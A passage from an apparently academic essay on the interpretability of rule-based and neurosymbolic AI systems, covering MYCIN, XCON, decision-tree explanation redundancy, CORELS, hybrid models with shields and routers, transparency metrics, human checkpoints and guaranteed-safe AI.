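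MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. It checked rule 543's conditions in order to find out whether the rule applied. If it had not yet established whether the patient had meningitis, it tried all the rules with conclusions about the infection, which led to further rules and to questions for the doctor. The order of the conditions therefore determined the order of the investigation. Whoever wrote the rule may have had a good medical reason for considering meningitis before bacteria, but that reason wasn't in the rule base, so the program couldn't give it. Clancey calls this missing knowledge "strategy".

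The order of the rules also affected the investigation, and that order was often arbitrary. When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them. A student who saw the program ask about alcoholism before steroids couldn't tell whether that sequence reflected good medical practice or only the order of data entry.

Some conditions were not medical evidence. For example, one rule required that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition let the program skip the question about alcoholism for children, because people assume that children are not alcoholics. Clancey calls this a screening clause. A reader could easily mistake it for a medical claim that alcoholism causes this kind of infection only in adults.

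Clancey describes a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by linking each to a stage in the process of infection. The program first removed the conditions that only screened others or set the context. In the vast majority of MYCIN's rules, this left one condition, which had been written in the same form as those removed.

Someone could understand every rule in MYCIN as a logical statement and still be unable to predict what the program would ask next or explain why the program would ask it. In his 1993 notes, Clancey describes how the team gave up the programmer's view that rules are modular and that people can change them independently, and came to see the rule base as something to design and maintain as a whole.

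This may partly be a fault of one early rule language rather than of rules in general. The order of the two conditions in the driving rule does not affect the decision, and Clancey's later system, NEOMYCIN, kept the strategy for diagnosis separate from the medical facts so that people could read both. But its readers had to understand both bodies of knowledge and how the program combined them.

### From one rule to six thousand

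A rule base can become too large to understand, so Lipton denies that rules are intrinsically interpretable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues agree that size matters, and distinguish the number of rules from the length of each one. More rules improve a model's performance but make it harder to interpret, and a rule with many conditions may be hard to interpret by itself.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe a rule base as moving down three levels of transparency as it grows. A small one is simulatable. It is only decomposable once it is too large to analyse except in small chunks, and only algorithmically transparent once people need mathematical tools to inspect its behaviour. Yet in the same table, they list post-hoc analysis as "not needed" for rule-based models in general, and as needed for neural networks and tree ensembles. By that classification, a vote among three trees with four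 leaves each needs post-hoc analysis, but a single tree with a million leaves does not.

This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, under which a model is transparent if people can understand it by itself. The best defence is probably that a program can analyse explicit rules exactly, whereas many post-hoc methods only approximate a network. This helps a regulator with a million leaves to search, but she would be relying on the program's answer without understanding the rules, much as people rely on an explanation of a network.

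The expert system XCON illustrates what such sizes mean in practice. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes an early version, which configured VAX-11/780 computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It determined whether a customer's order needed changes for the computer to work, and drew diagrams of how the components fitted together. DEC's manufacturing staff used it regularly. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. The system still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

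Reading each rule would not have been enough to understand XCON. At one minute per rule, a person would need about 103 hours, or two and a half working weeks, to read all 6,200 rules once. At a rate of 3,100 changes a year, about 150 rules would have changed in that time. The reader would also need to know how the rules affected each other. XCON was a production system, so a rule acted whenever its conditions matched the current state of the task, and could change that state for all the other rules. The rules form about 19 million pairs. Most pairs presumably never interact, but nobody can tell which ones do by looking at a single rule.

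XCON is weaker evidence against the second step than it may seem. Large programs of any kind are hard to maintain, and DEC's engineers must have understood a good deal to change thousands of rules a year. DEC also kept using rules. It designed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the system in it to make maintenance easier. XCON does show that a system can consist entirely of explicit rules, and work well, while the people responsible for it find it increasingly difficult to manage. The inference from "each rule" to "the whole rule base" holds only if the rule base is small enough, or is structured so that a person can understand one part without reading the rest.

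### Conditions that make no difference

The path that a refused applicant's case followed through a decision tree can mislead her, even when the tree is small. This weakens the argument that few people need to understand a whole rule base because the path for their own case is enough.

One path in the driving tree contains an irrelevant condition. The tree tests for a red light first and a pedestrian second, so when the car stops for a pedestrian at a green light, the path is "if there is no red light and there is a pedestrian, stop". The first condition is irrelevant because the car would have stopped for the pedestrian whatever the light. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) uses a tree of the same form as its first example and calls such a path explanation-redundant.

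The effect is worse in larger trees. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a steady job and savings, or if she has a guarantor and a deposit. A tree for this policy might be:

```
Steady job?
  yes: Savings?
         yes: approve
         no:  Guarantor?
                yes: Deposit?   yes: approve   no: refuse
                no:  refuse
  no:  Guarantor?
         yes: Deposit?   yes: approve   no: refuse
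         no:  refuse
```

An applicant has a steady job but no savings and no guarantor. If the bank copies the path the program followed into a letter, it will tell her that it refused the loan because she has a steady job, no savings and no guarantor. The program did test whether she had a steady job, but this played no part in the refusal, because without savings or a guarantor the bank would have refused her either way.

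A program can find redundant conditions by trying to drop them one at a time. It drops "steady job" and checks every path that ends in "approve". One path requires savings and the other two require a guarantor, so all three still conflict with the remaining conditions, and "steady job" is redundant. If the program then drops "no savings", the path "steady job, savings: approve" no longer conflicts with the remaining condition, so "no savings" has to stay. "No guarantor" has to stay for the same reason.

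Izza and colleagues prove that the excess can be arbitrarily large. With ten pairs of conditions instead of the bank's two, some paths contain 20 conditions although two are enough. The excess comes from the tree format, in which every case must go through the earlier conditions before it reaches the ones that matter. It isn't due to careless construction, since removing any node from these trees would make some outputs wrong.

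Learned trees have the same problem. Izza and colleagues tested trees from well-known learning programs on public datasets and found that, for many datasets, most paths were redundant. In some trees, redundant paths covered as much as 98% of all possible inputs. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reports redundancy even in trees designed to be as small and readable as possible. One such tree, built by a method in the same family as GOSDT, had a path that tested five features when two were enough.

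They conclude that if interpretability means having short explanations, decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable. The condition is important. A person who reads a path learns nothing false about when the tree gives that output, though she may wrongly infer that every condition on it mattered. Removing the redundant conditions is also cheap, and Izza and colleagues report that it takes negligible computing time. (This doesn't contradict the proof by Barceló and colleagues that finding a minimum sufficient reason in a tree is NP-complete. The quick method finds a reason from which nothing more can be dropped, but a different and shorter reason may exist.)

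The remedy is itself a post-hoc explanation, since a separate program produces it after training, but it is exact, unlike a saliency map or a LIME approximation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that trees never need such analysis, at least if an applicant is to receive only the conditions that affected the decision. The example also makes it harder to apply the EU Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied". The bank's program did check whether the applicant had a job, so a letter that reports every check is faithful to the procedure, but a letter that reports only the two decisive conditions is more useful to someone who wants to contest the result.

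### A short list and a secret score

The case for rules is strongest when they are few. Rudin's main example is a list learned by CORELS, an algorithm that she helped to develop, from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
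3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, these short rules predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. A defendant can apply them to himself in a few seconds and correct a mistake in his record. He can also see that the prediction can depend on sex, which he may want to object to. The rules predict arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, but not for a woman of the same age with the same record. No outsider can establish this kind of fact about COMPAS by reading it.

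A reader can easily spot the redundancy in the list. If a 19-year-old man has five prior offences, the first rule decides his case, but the third would have given the same answer whatever his age or sex. Izza and colleagues conjecture that rule lists have redundancies like those in decision trees. A reader would probably miss them in a list of 50 rules.

If understanding this list means being able to apply it, the first two steps of the argument hold. But the list provides no more justification for its rules than MYCIN did. MYCIN's rules at least had authors who might have known why they were right, whereas no person decided that young men should be considered dangerous until they turn 21. In Clancey's classification, a rule like this would express an empirical association, a correlation that people have observed without understanding the process behind it.

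CORELS does give a different kind of reason. It searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases that the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ (lambda) is a penalty that the designer chooses. With λ = 0.01, a rule earns its place only if removing it would add at least one error per 100 training cases. The algorithm can also prove that no other list built from the same candidate conditions has a lower total. The bank's three-rule list from a heuristic search had no such guarantee. So if someone asks why a rule is in the list, there is a precise answer about the data, though none about why young men are arrested more often.

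The rule list has two advantages over COMPAS, because it is both short and public. If the owners of COMPAS published their formula, it might still be too long to check by hand. A short public score that added a few points for age and for each prior offence would be nearly as easy to use as the list. Rudin's example is therefore a strong argument for small, published models, but only a weak one for rules in particular.

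### Whether shorter rules are more convincing

CORELS penalises length on the assumption that people find short models easier to understand, and Izza and colleagues treat brevity as the measure of interpretability. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, by Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020), questions whether people also find short rules more plausible. They define plausibility roughly as how likely a user is to accept the model as an explanation for a prediction. In a crowdsourcing study with about 3,000 judgements, they found no strong preference for simple rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains.

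They connect this with known biases in human judgement, including the conjunction fallacy. In the classic experiment, people read about a politically active woman called Linda, and many judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A fitting detail makes a statement more convincing, even though adding it cannot make the statement more probable. Similarly, "refuse the loan if the applicant has missed three payments and has no savings" may sound better founded than "refuse the loan if the applicant has missed three payments", even if the second rule is equally accurate and covers more cases.

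Removing an irrelevant condition makes an explanation more informative about what mattered, but may make it less persuasive. The study gives designers a reason not to treat acceptance as evidence of understanding, and not to assume that the shortest rule will persuade a sceptical doctor. The doctor may want to see the condition that connects the rule to something she knows, which is close to what Clancey found missing from MYCIN. The study doesn't justify putting the condition back, though, because a plausible rule isn't necessarily one that people can apply correctly, and the experiments on decision sets described earlier found that extra lines slowed people down.

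### Whether rules cost accuracy

Even perfectly understandable rules would be a poor choice if they made many more mistakes than the alternatives. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept a trade-off between performance and transparency, and say that single decision trees generalise less well to new cases than other models. Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off for data whose columns are meaningful.

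*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. The task was to choose between two classes in 79 of the datasets, such as approving or refusing a loan, and to predict a number, such as a price, in the other 137. The methods included ordinary decision trees, limited to a depth of six to keep them readable, and GOSDT for the two-class tasks.

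For predicting numbers, the methods ranked clearly, with the explainable boosting machine first. It adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so a person can see the effect of each as a curve. Decision trees were in the bottom group. One likely reason is that a tree predicts the same number for every case that reaches a given leaf. A tree of depth six has at most 64 leaves, so it can predict at most 64 different prices. Trees ranked even lower when Billa and colleagues tested the methods on a range of values left out of the training data, such as the highest quarter.

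For choosing between two classes, the explainable boosting machine did slightly better than the other methods, and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly. The results of the rest, including both kinds of tree, overlapped too much to give a stable ranking. Neither a dataset's size nor various measures of its difficulty reliably predicted which method would do best on it.

Billa and colleagues also found that GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes than the ordinary trees and were only slightly less accurate. The main drawback of the smaller trees was that GOSDT took about 100 times as long to train, which would hardly matter to a bank that retrains its model once a month.

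The benchmark doesn't settle the dispute between Rudin and her critics, because it includes no black-box models. Billa and colleagues cite work by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, but that work concerns additive models like the explainable boosting machine. The benchmark also lacks a method that learns rule lists, so trees are used as a proxy for them. It does show that requiring a rule-based model can affect accuracy differently from requiring an interpretable one. A designer who needs to predict a number may lose accuracy by insisting on a tree when another readable model would do better. For a yes-or-no decision on tabular data, she has little reason to expect a tree to do worse than most other readable models, though she can only find out by trying several.

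All of this evidence comes from tables, in which someone has already counted the prior offences or recorded the income. With camera images, another component has to detect a pedestrian before a rule about pedestrians can apply.

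## Systems that combine learned components with rules

A person can fully understand a set of rules without understanding the system that uses them. The third step in the argument for calling rule-based systems transparent goes from understanding the rules to understanding the system, and whether that step is justified depends largely on what the rules do. They may process a network's outputs, veto its actions, handle some cases in its place, shape its training, or describe it afterwards.

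*Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot, 2023) describes another way to classify mixed systems, by Kautz, which sorts them into six types according to how their networks and symbols are connected. But someone who wants to know why a system made a decision first has to know what part, if any, the rules played in it.

### One decision under five arrangements

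Suppose a self-driving car approaches a crossing at dusk. The light is green, but a man in dark clothes is walking across, and the car doesn't brake. An engineer has to find out why.

In the driving controller, a network supplies facts to a rule. The record shows 0.05 for "red light" and 0.1 for "pedestrian", so the engineer knows the network failed, but not why. She can also enter 0.9 for "pedestrian" and confirm that the car would have stopped.

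A shield is a set of rules that checks every action a network proposes and blocks or replaces the forbidden ones. Suppose one network drives a car, and the shield forbids the car to enter a crossing while a pedestrian is there. The shield relies on a second network to detect pedestrians. At dusk, this detector misses a man in the crossing, so the shield approves the driving network's proposal to continue at 40 km/h. The engineer then has to explain both why the detector missed the man and why the driving network proposed to continue. If the shield had blocked the proposal, its rule would have fully explained the block, but not why the network had proposed something dangerous. A shield lets people read the limits on what the car may do, but it doesn't explain the car's choices within those limits.

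A router sends some inputs to rules and the rest to a network. The rules need inputs they can use directly, so suppose that traffic lights broadcast their colour by radio. If the broadcast is red, a rule stops the car, and anyone can state the full reason. Otherwise, a network decides from the camera image, and an engineer reviewing the decision has only that image and the output, such as "go".

Engineers can also use rules only in training, by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the network's outputs break them. Suppose a network outputs a score p for "pedestrian" and a score s for "stop", and the penalty is p × (1 − s). Scores of p = 0.9 and s = 0.2 give a penalty of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so training pushes the network to raise s when p is high. But training can also reduce the penalty by lowering p, since p = 0.1 and s = 0.2 give only 0.08. The finished car contains no explicit rule to consult.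 If a man is in the road at dusk and the network outputs p = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the car may drive at him even though the penalty for those scores would be only 0.095.

In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a paper from a workshop run by the French research organisation CNRS, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) warn that such penalties permit trade-offs and can't guarantee that the network will comply on future inputs. They add that people can inspect how explicit rules led to a result, but lose this ability when engineers build the rules into a training objective.

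Finally, engineers can extract rules from a finished network. The simplest way is to record the network's outputs on many inputs and train a decision tree to reproduce them. The tree needs readable inputs, so the engineer might label each test image with the light level, the colour of the person's clothes and whether anyone was on the crossing. If one path in the tree leads from a dark street and dark clothes to "no pedestrian reported", she has her best hypothesis so far. It is still only a hypothesis, because a tree can match a network's outputs without computing them the same way, as in the dispute over COMPAS. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes a more ambitious aim, to translate a network's internal representations into executable rules. If the translation were accurate, those rules would be more likely to be faithful to the network.

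She might also replace the network with the extracted rules. But the rules need as input whether a person in dark clothes is on the crossing, and in a moving car that input will come from another network.

### Where the rules come from

Rules that people write differ from extracted rules in what they explain. Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, make this point about the "truly explainable" system of Doran and colleagues, in which a reasoning engine uses a store of facts to explain a decision. As Bennetot and colleagues read the proposal, a black box still produces the final output, and people supply the facts from outside. Nothing connects those facts to the black box's calculation, so the explanation covers what the network should have learned, which may have little to do with what it did learn.

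They consider letting the reasoning engine make the decision from features that the network detects, which is how the driving controller works. The explanation would then match the reasoning but still wouldn't cover why the network detected those features. They also think this would waste some of the network's ability.

Bennetot and colleagues propose building the store of facts from the network itself. They are right that a rule can describe a network's mistakes only if it comes from the network. If old people appear beside park benches more often than young people do in the training photographs, the network may label anybody near a bench as a senior. No person would write that down as a rule, but a good extraction method might find it. However, Bennetot and colleagues had not yet tested their system, and they planned to extract only lists of words that the network tends to confuse, such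 as "man", "boy" and "senior".

### Verdicts under the definitions

The next table applies Lipton's first two levels of transparency, Creel's three forms and Doran and colleagues' classes to the five arrangements. It assumes that the rules are few and clear and that the car keeps full logs.

| Arrangement | Simulatable | Decomposable | Functional transparency | Structural transparency | Run transparency | Doran and colleagues' class |
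|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network supplies facts to rules | Rules only | Down to the reported facts | Rules only | Rules only | Image, scores and the rule applied | Comprehensible |
| Shield | Shield only | Shield only | Limits on actions, but not the choice of action | Shield only | Proposal, reported facts and verdict | Opaque, with an interpretable check |
| Router | Only the cases that rules decide | Only the rules | Only the cases that rules decide | Only the rules | Which part decided, and by which rule, if any | Interpretable for some inputs, opaque for others |
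| Rules only in training | No | No | No | No | Input and output | Opaque |
| Extracted rules, with the network still deciding | Extracted rules only | Extracted rules only | Approximate at best | No | Input and output | Opaque, or comprehensible if the rules appear with each output |

No system in the table is simulatable as a whole, so the third step fails in every row by Lipton's strictest standard. It can still succeed for narrower questions. In the first row, understanding the rules is enough to understand how reported facts lead to every decision the system makes. With a router, it is enough to understand some decisions from beginning to end, but it doesn't help with the others. If a manufacturer advertises rules that it used only in training, even a customer who understands them perfectly knows only what the network was supposed to learn.

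Zhang and Sheng's survey *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) suggests that low explainability is common in systems that combine neural networks with symbols. They sorted 191 studies into five classes of explainability, according to whether people can read what passes between the network and the symbols, and whether they can follow the decision. The lowest class has 74 studies, the next has 110, and the other three have seven in total. Zhang and Sheng conclude that the gains in explainability from adding symbols are "less evident than imagined".

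Zhang and Sheng apply a strict standard, however. One system in their lowest class uses a network to extract concepts such as colour and shape from images, then applies explicit rules to them. It closely resembles the driving controller. They accept that its reasoning is explicit, but rate it low because the step from image to concept is hidden in the network's weights. Doran and colleagues would probably call the same system comprehensible. Both judgements are defensible, because the first concerns how the system extracts concepts and the second concerns what people can do with them.

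### The share of inputs decided by rules

For routers, researchers have proposed a number. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, define the transparency of a hybrid model as the percentage of the data that its interpretable part processes. (The definition had already appeared in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018).) If D is the whole dataset and Dᵢ the part that the rules decide, then

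transparency = |Dᵢ| / |D|.

A model made only of rules scores 1, and a black box alone scores 0. In Wang and Lin's version with rules, the system answers yes if any rule in a positive set applies. Otherwise, it answers no if any rule in a negative set applies. Cases that match no rule go to the black box.

Suppose a bank processes 1,000 loan applications this way:

| | Decided by rules | Decided by network | Share decided by rules |
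|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 120 | 83% |
| Refused | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| All | 700 | 300 | 70% |

The bank can truthfully report a transparency of 70%, but the network made nearly two-thirds of the refusals, and most people who want a reason are those who were refused. This pattern is likely, because rules work best on easy cases, and when most of a bank's customers are sound, the easy cases are approvals.

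The figure can also change without any change to the system. Suppose that 800 of the applicants have salaries and 200 are self-employed, and that the rules decide 80% of the first group and 30% of the second. The rules then decide 640 + 60 = 700 of the 1,000 applicants, or 70%. If next year's 1,000 applicants are split evenly between the two groups, the rules will decide 400 + 150 = 550, and transparency will fall to 55%. In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) define transparency as the probability that a random input falls in the region where the rules apply. They note that nobody can calculate it exactly, because the true distribution of inputs is unknown, so people have to estimate it by counting cases.

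The percentage of cases decided by rules also doesn't show whether people can read the rules, since three rules and 3,000 rules can both decide 70% of cases. Wang and Lin measure interpretability separately, by the total number of conditions in the rules. Their training method weighs errors, conditions and transparency against each other.

Ferry and colleagues also show that the measure can differ between systems that behave identically. They draw four hybrid models that give the same output for every input but assign different regions to their interpretable parts. For example, if the bank's network already approves everyone with savings above £50,000, the bank can add a rule that approves them and raise its transparency without changing a single decision. This is a real improvement because the rule now decides those cases, so an applicant can rely on it completely, whereas an explanation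 added afterwards would only approximate the network. Wang and Lin designed their method to find regions like this, where a black box is "overkill".

A router may make fewer mistakes than the network alone. Ferry and colleagues illustrate why with a board of 36 squares. A model colours each square in one of two colours, so there are 2³⁶ possible colourings. Suppose the middle 16 squares can be treated as four large ones. The outer 20 squares then allow 2²⁰ colourings and the middle allows 2⁴, giving 2²⁴ in total, 4,096 times fewer than before. With fewer candidates, training is less likely to settle on one that fits the examples by luck. Their mathematical bound on the chance of large errors is tightest at an intermediate level of transparency, but they caution that the bound is loose and that designers have to find the best level by experiment. In their experiments, partly transparent hybrids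 matched or beat a standalone black box.

The measure does not work for the driving controller. The stopping rule processes every input, so the controller is 100% transparent under the definition, even though a network contributes to every decision. Wang and Lin's definition makes sense only when the rules use inputs that people already understand.

### Explaining a decision backwards

Besides recording which of the network's outputs led to a decision, the controller's rule can show which of them are worth explaining. In *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe a program that first finds a sufficient reason for the decision, meaning a set of the network's outputs that guarantees it. For each output in that set, the program then finds a set of pixels that guarantees the output. The explanation consists of all these pixels.

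In one of their examples, a network reads six handwritten binary digits and a rule decides whether the first three make a larger number than the last three. The digits are 000 and 101, or 0 and 5, so the answer is no. The first digit of each number is enough to explain this, because a three-digit binary number starting with 0 is at most 3 and one starting with 1 is at least 4. The program then only has to explain why the network read those two images as 0 and 1.

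Paul and colleagues also tested the method on a puzzle in which a network labels the 25 cells of a grid as empty, actor, flag or ghost, and a program finds the length of the shortest path from actor to flag that avoids the ghosts. On average, the backward explanations involved between four and five cells and about 1,600 of the 10,000 pixels. The answer is guaranteed to stay the same as long as those pixels do. Each explanation took about eight minutes to compute. They also treated the whole system as a black box and applied SHAP, a popular method that estimates each input's contribution. SHAP took almost 21 hours per explanation and picked out pixels scattered over all 25 cells. Paul and colleagues say these explanations made no sense.

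This is strong evidence that a readable rule helps people explain other things besides the rule itself. But the method would help less with the car at dusk. When the car stops for a pedestrian, a patch of pixels showing that person may be enough to guarantee the network's report. When the car drives on, it does so because the network reported neither a red light nor a pedestrian, so both reports need explaining. A set of pixels that guarantees "no pedestrian" has to rule out a clearly visible pedestrian anywhere else in the image, so it will probably cover most of the scene. Limiting the program to images close to the original makes explanations shorter but the guarantee weaker.

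Paul and colleagues also require the network's inputs to be independent of each other, as separate images of digits are. The controller does not meet this requirement because it derives both facts from one image. The pixels for the two facts together would still guarantee the decision, but the program could no longer ensure that none of them are redundant.

The size of the network is a greater obstacle. The digit reader had two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The larger networks that Paul and colleagues used to solve the same puzzles without rules were already too big for the formal method to explain in a reasonable time, and a car's camera network would be bigger still. Even with a faster method, the last part of the explanation would be a list of pixels. The engineer would know exactly which pixels were enough to produce the network's output, but would still have to work out what the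 network had detected in them.

### Interpretable by design, on two conditions

Marra and colleagues write that mixed systems "can typically be regarded as interpretable by design" if the symbolic reasoning has limited complexity and the symbols have the same meanings in the network and in the rules. People can then trace which symbols produced a prediction and how, and can correct a wrong symbol to improve the result.

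The first condition can exclude even systems whose constraints anyone can read. Marra and colleagues recommend combining networks with solvers that can reason over millions of variables, which no human can do. Such a solver may produce a timetable from explicit constraints, but nobody could follow the millions of steps in between. The more a system benefits from reasoning at this scale, the less likely it is to be interpretable by their standard. The second condition is about what the symbols mean, and a system can violate it even when every output is correct.

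Marra and colleagues also concede that when both conditions hold, the explanations are faithful to the explicit reasoning but "do not by themselves explain how the neural component produced its symbols". They suggest studying that part with other methods, including those of mechanistic interpretability. So their claim fits Miller's definition of interpretability only for observers who are satisfied with causes that begin at the symbols, which excludes the engineer investigating the missed pedestrian.

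### Checkpoints

Another approach is to ask where people can step in before a system acts. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that explaining the effects of an AI agent's outputs afterwards is too late, because those effects can be irreversible. Yang calls a model generatively interpretable if its calculation passes through checkpoints that are "semantically meaningful to humans natively", so that nobody needs a separate tool to discover what they mean, and "causally intervenable by construction", so that changing a checkpoint's value changes whatever depends on it.

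Yang's example is a customer-service agent that handles a refund request. It has a checkpoint at the refund amount because mistakes there are costly. Suppose a customer returns headphones that cost £80, and the network misreads the receipt and enters £800. If the company holds every refund over £200 for approval, an employee checks the amount against the receipt and changes it to £80, which the agent uses in all its later steps. If the system had turned messages directly into payments, the employee could only have tried to recover the money.

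Designers fix in advance what a checkpoint means, but its value is unknown until the system runs. Yang accepts that an opaque calculation, such as a neural network, fills in the value. If a network reads £800, for example, the checkpoint is useful even though the step before it is opaque, because the person using it doesn't need to know why the network read that figure.

Yang argues that this is the weakest requirement that lets people inspect and correct a language model before it acts. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough, because the text may not reflect the calculation behind it. Nor is a single checkpoint, which shows only one stage of a process with many steps. But requiring every part of the model to be readable would be too strict, since networks get some of their capacity from superposition, which packs many concepts into fewer neurons.

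The driving controller does not meet Yang's definition, because it has only one human-readable stage between image and decision. An engineer could add more, such as "moving object", "distance" and "in the car's path", which would help her locate a fault. If the record for the man at dusk showed a moving object ten metres ahead that the network had classed as a shadow, she would know much more than she does from a score of 0.1.

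But checkpoints help only if someone can tell that a value is wrong and has time to change it. The employee has a receipt and perhaps several hours, while nobody in a moving car can compare a list of scores with the street and correct it within half a second. Yang also presents no experiments and acknowledges that most existing systems of this kind use small networks and work only in narrow domains. The proposal is therefore more convincing for refunds than for traffic, and it remains unproven for large language models in general.

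### Whether understanding adds up

Adding checkpoints to a system adds parts, and understanding the parts may not be enough to understand the whole. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues that interpretability doesn't compose, meaning that people can connect things they understand, in ways they understand, and get something they don't. For example, someone can know how a transistor works, how transistors make up a processor, how to program the processor, and how to write and train a neural network on it, without knowing what the trained network is doing.

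This refutes any general principle that a system is understandable if its parts are, but it doesn't show that such combinations can never be understood. People can run and repair chip factories and operating systems with millions of parts because they chose the parts and connections to make this possible. They don't understand these systems well enough to rule out every dangerous fault, but they understand them far better than they do a large neural network.

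Krueger (2022), in *Cars and Elephants*, develops this reply into a case for modular and neurosymbolic design. If networks consist of simple parts that researchers can identify, engineers should be able to build systems from such parts, which may be easier than taking apart a finished network. Krueger compares this to repairing a broken car, which is easier than making an elephant safe to drive. Koen Holtman, replying to Krueger, compares a neural network to a program by an amateur who has adjusted it until it passes every test. He says software engineers who want provable safety gave up trying to prove such programs safe long ago, and instead design programs to be provable from the start.

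Wentworth replied to Krueger that a modular structure is of limited use if nobody reliably knows what the signals passed between modules mean. Engineers can't just train a network to output certain symbols and assume the symbols mean what the engineers intended. He supports building readable logic on top of networks, but thinks interpretability research must first find the right structures inside the network to connect to the symbols. Krueger answered that people might gain justified confidence in the symbols in other ways, such as through experiments or a better theory of how training gives symbols their meaning.

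The transistor example and the reply to Krueger show different weaknesses in the third step of the argument for rules. The first is that understandable parts can combine into something too complicated to understand. This applies to XCON, with its thousands of interacting rules, but barely applies to the driving controller, which has only two parts and a simple connection between them. The controller has the second weakness, because one of its parts was never understandable and connects to the rule only through its labels. Modular design addresses the first weakness well. For the second, it usefully helps the engineer find which module to investigate, but she still has to do the investigation.

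### Shields and guaranteed safety

Some safety proposals aim to work without anyone understanding the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. People can check the proof without knowing how the AI system works, so a system could in principle be provably safe and almost completely opaque.

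A shield applies the same idea on a smaller scale. Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging a network to follow a rule, as a penalty in training does, and enforcing the rule while the system runs. A shield enforces the rule. If engineers prove that the car always brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian ahead, the car will brake then regardless of the driving network's output. The guarantee covers situations that nobody tested, which is a great advantage over testing alone.

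But as Marra and colleagues point out, the guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. Suppose the car encounters 50 pedestrians a day who require it to stop, and the detector misses one in 1,000. The shield will then miss a pedestrian about once every 20 days, even though the proof is still correct. If the driving network uses the same detector, it will miss the same person. Adding a separate radar that misses one in 100 would reduce the combined rate to one in 100,000, or about once in five and a half years, but only if the two sensors fail independently. Heavy rain that blinds both would make misses far more frequent. These rates have to be measured by testing the sensors, because they can't be derived from the proof.

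The shield also has to intervene early enough. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, even with no reaction delay. If the shield only forbids entering an occupied crossing, someone may step out ten metres ahead, when every available action breaks the rule. To prevent this, the shield has to slow the car before anyone steps out, so it needs a model of what pedestrians might do next. Marra and colleagues note that looking further ahead can make the calculation much harder, and that uncertainty may force designers to settle for probabilistic guarantees.

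The specification may also be wrong. A proof shows only that the system satisfies the formula, so someone still has to judge whether the formula matches what people want. People can read a specification, but the capture-the-flag experiment suggests that they may approve one that allows the outcome it was meant to prevent.

The approach is still useful despite these objections, because a proof with stated assumptions gives inspectors a list of things to check, which is better than having to trust the whole system. Where full guarantees aren't possible, Marra and colleagues suggest partial ones, such as proofs that hold only under specified operating conditions. A manufacturer might guarantee its shield only in daylight and dry weather, and have the car hand control to a driver in other conditions. But Marra and colleagues also say that researchers have yet to establish when guarantees about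 individual components extend to the complete system. For the car, that means showing that "pedestrian" in the shield's rule correctly identifies the people on the crossing, which the proof assumes.

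## The meaning of the symbols that the rules use

The fourth step in the argument for calling rule-based systems transparent is that the symbols in the rules mean what their names suggest. For example, a proof about a shield's rule and a plain reading of the controller's rule both rely on "pedestrian" referring to pedestrians. People easily miss this step because they read the rule in English and supply the meanings themselves.

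### Names and meanings

Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who described R1) warned against this mistake in his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his complaint about researchers who named parts of their programs things like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics. He argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to demonstrate, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He advised the researcher to call the loop "G0034" instead, and see if he could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

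He proposed the same test for the facts stored in a program. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* gives his example of programs that represented happiness as a state of mind by linking the symbols HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If a programmer renames the second symbol, the stored fact becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott said "looks much more dubious". The essay then renames every symbol, giving G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could tell whether that was about happiness, apples or hamburgers.

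Under this test, the driving rule becomes "if G1 or G2, then G3". Its table still has four rows, and G1 is still a sufficient reason for G3. But a reader can't tell whether the rule controls a car or a burglar alarm, so the connection between G1 and red lights must come from outside the rule.

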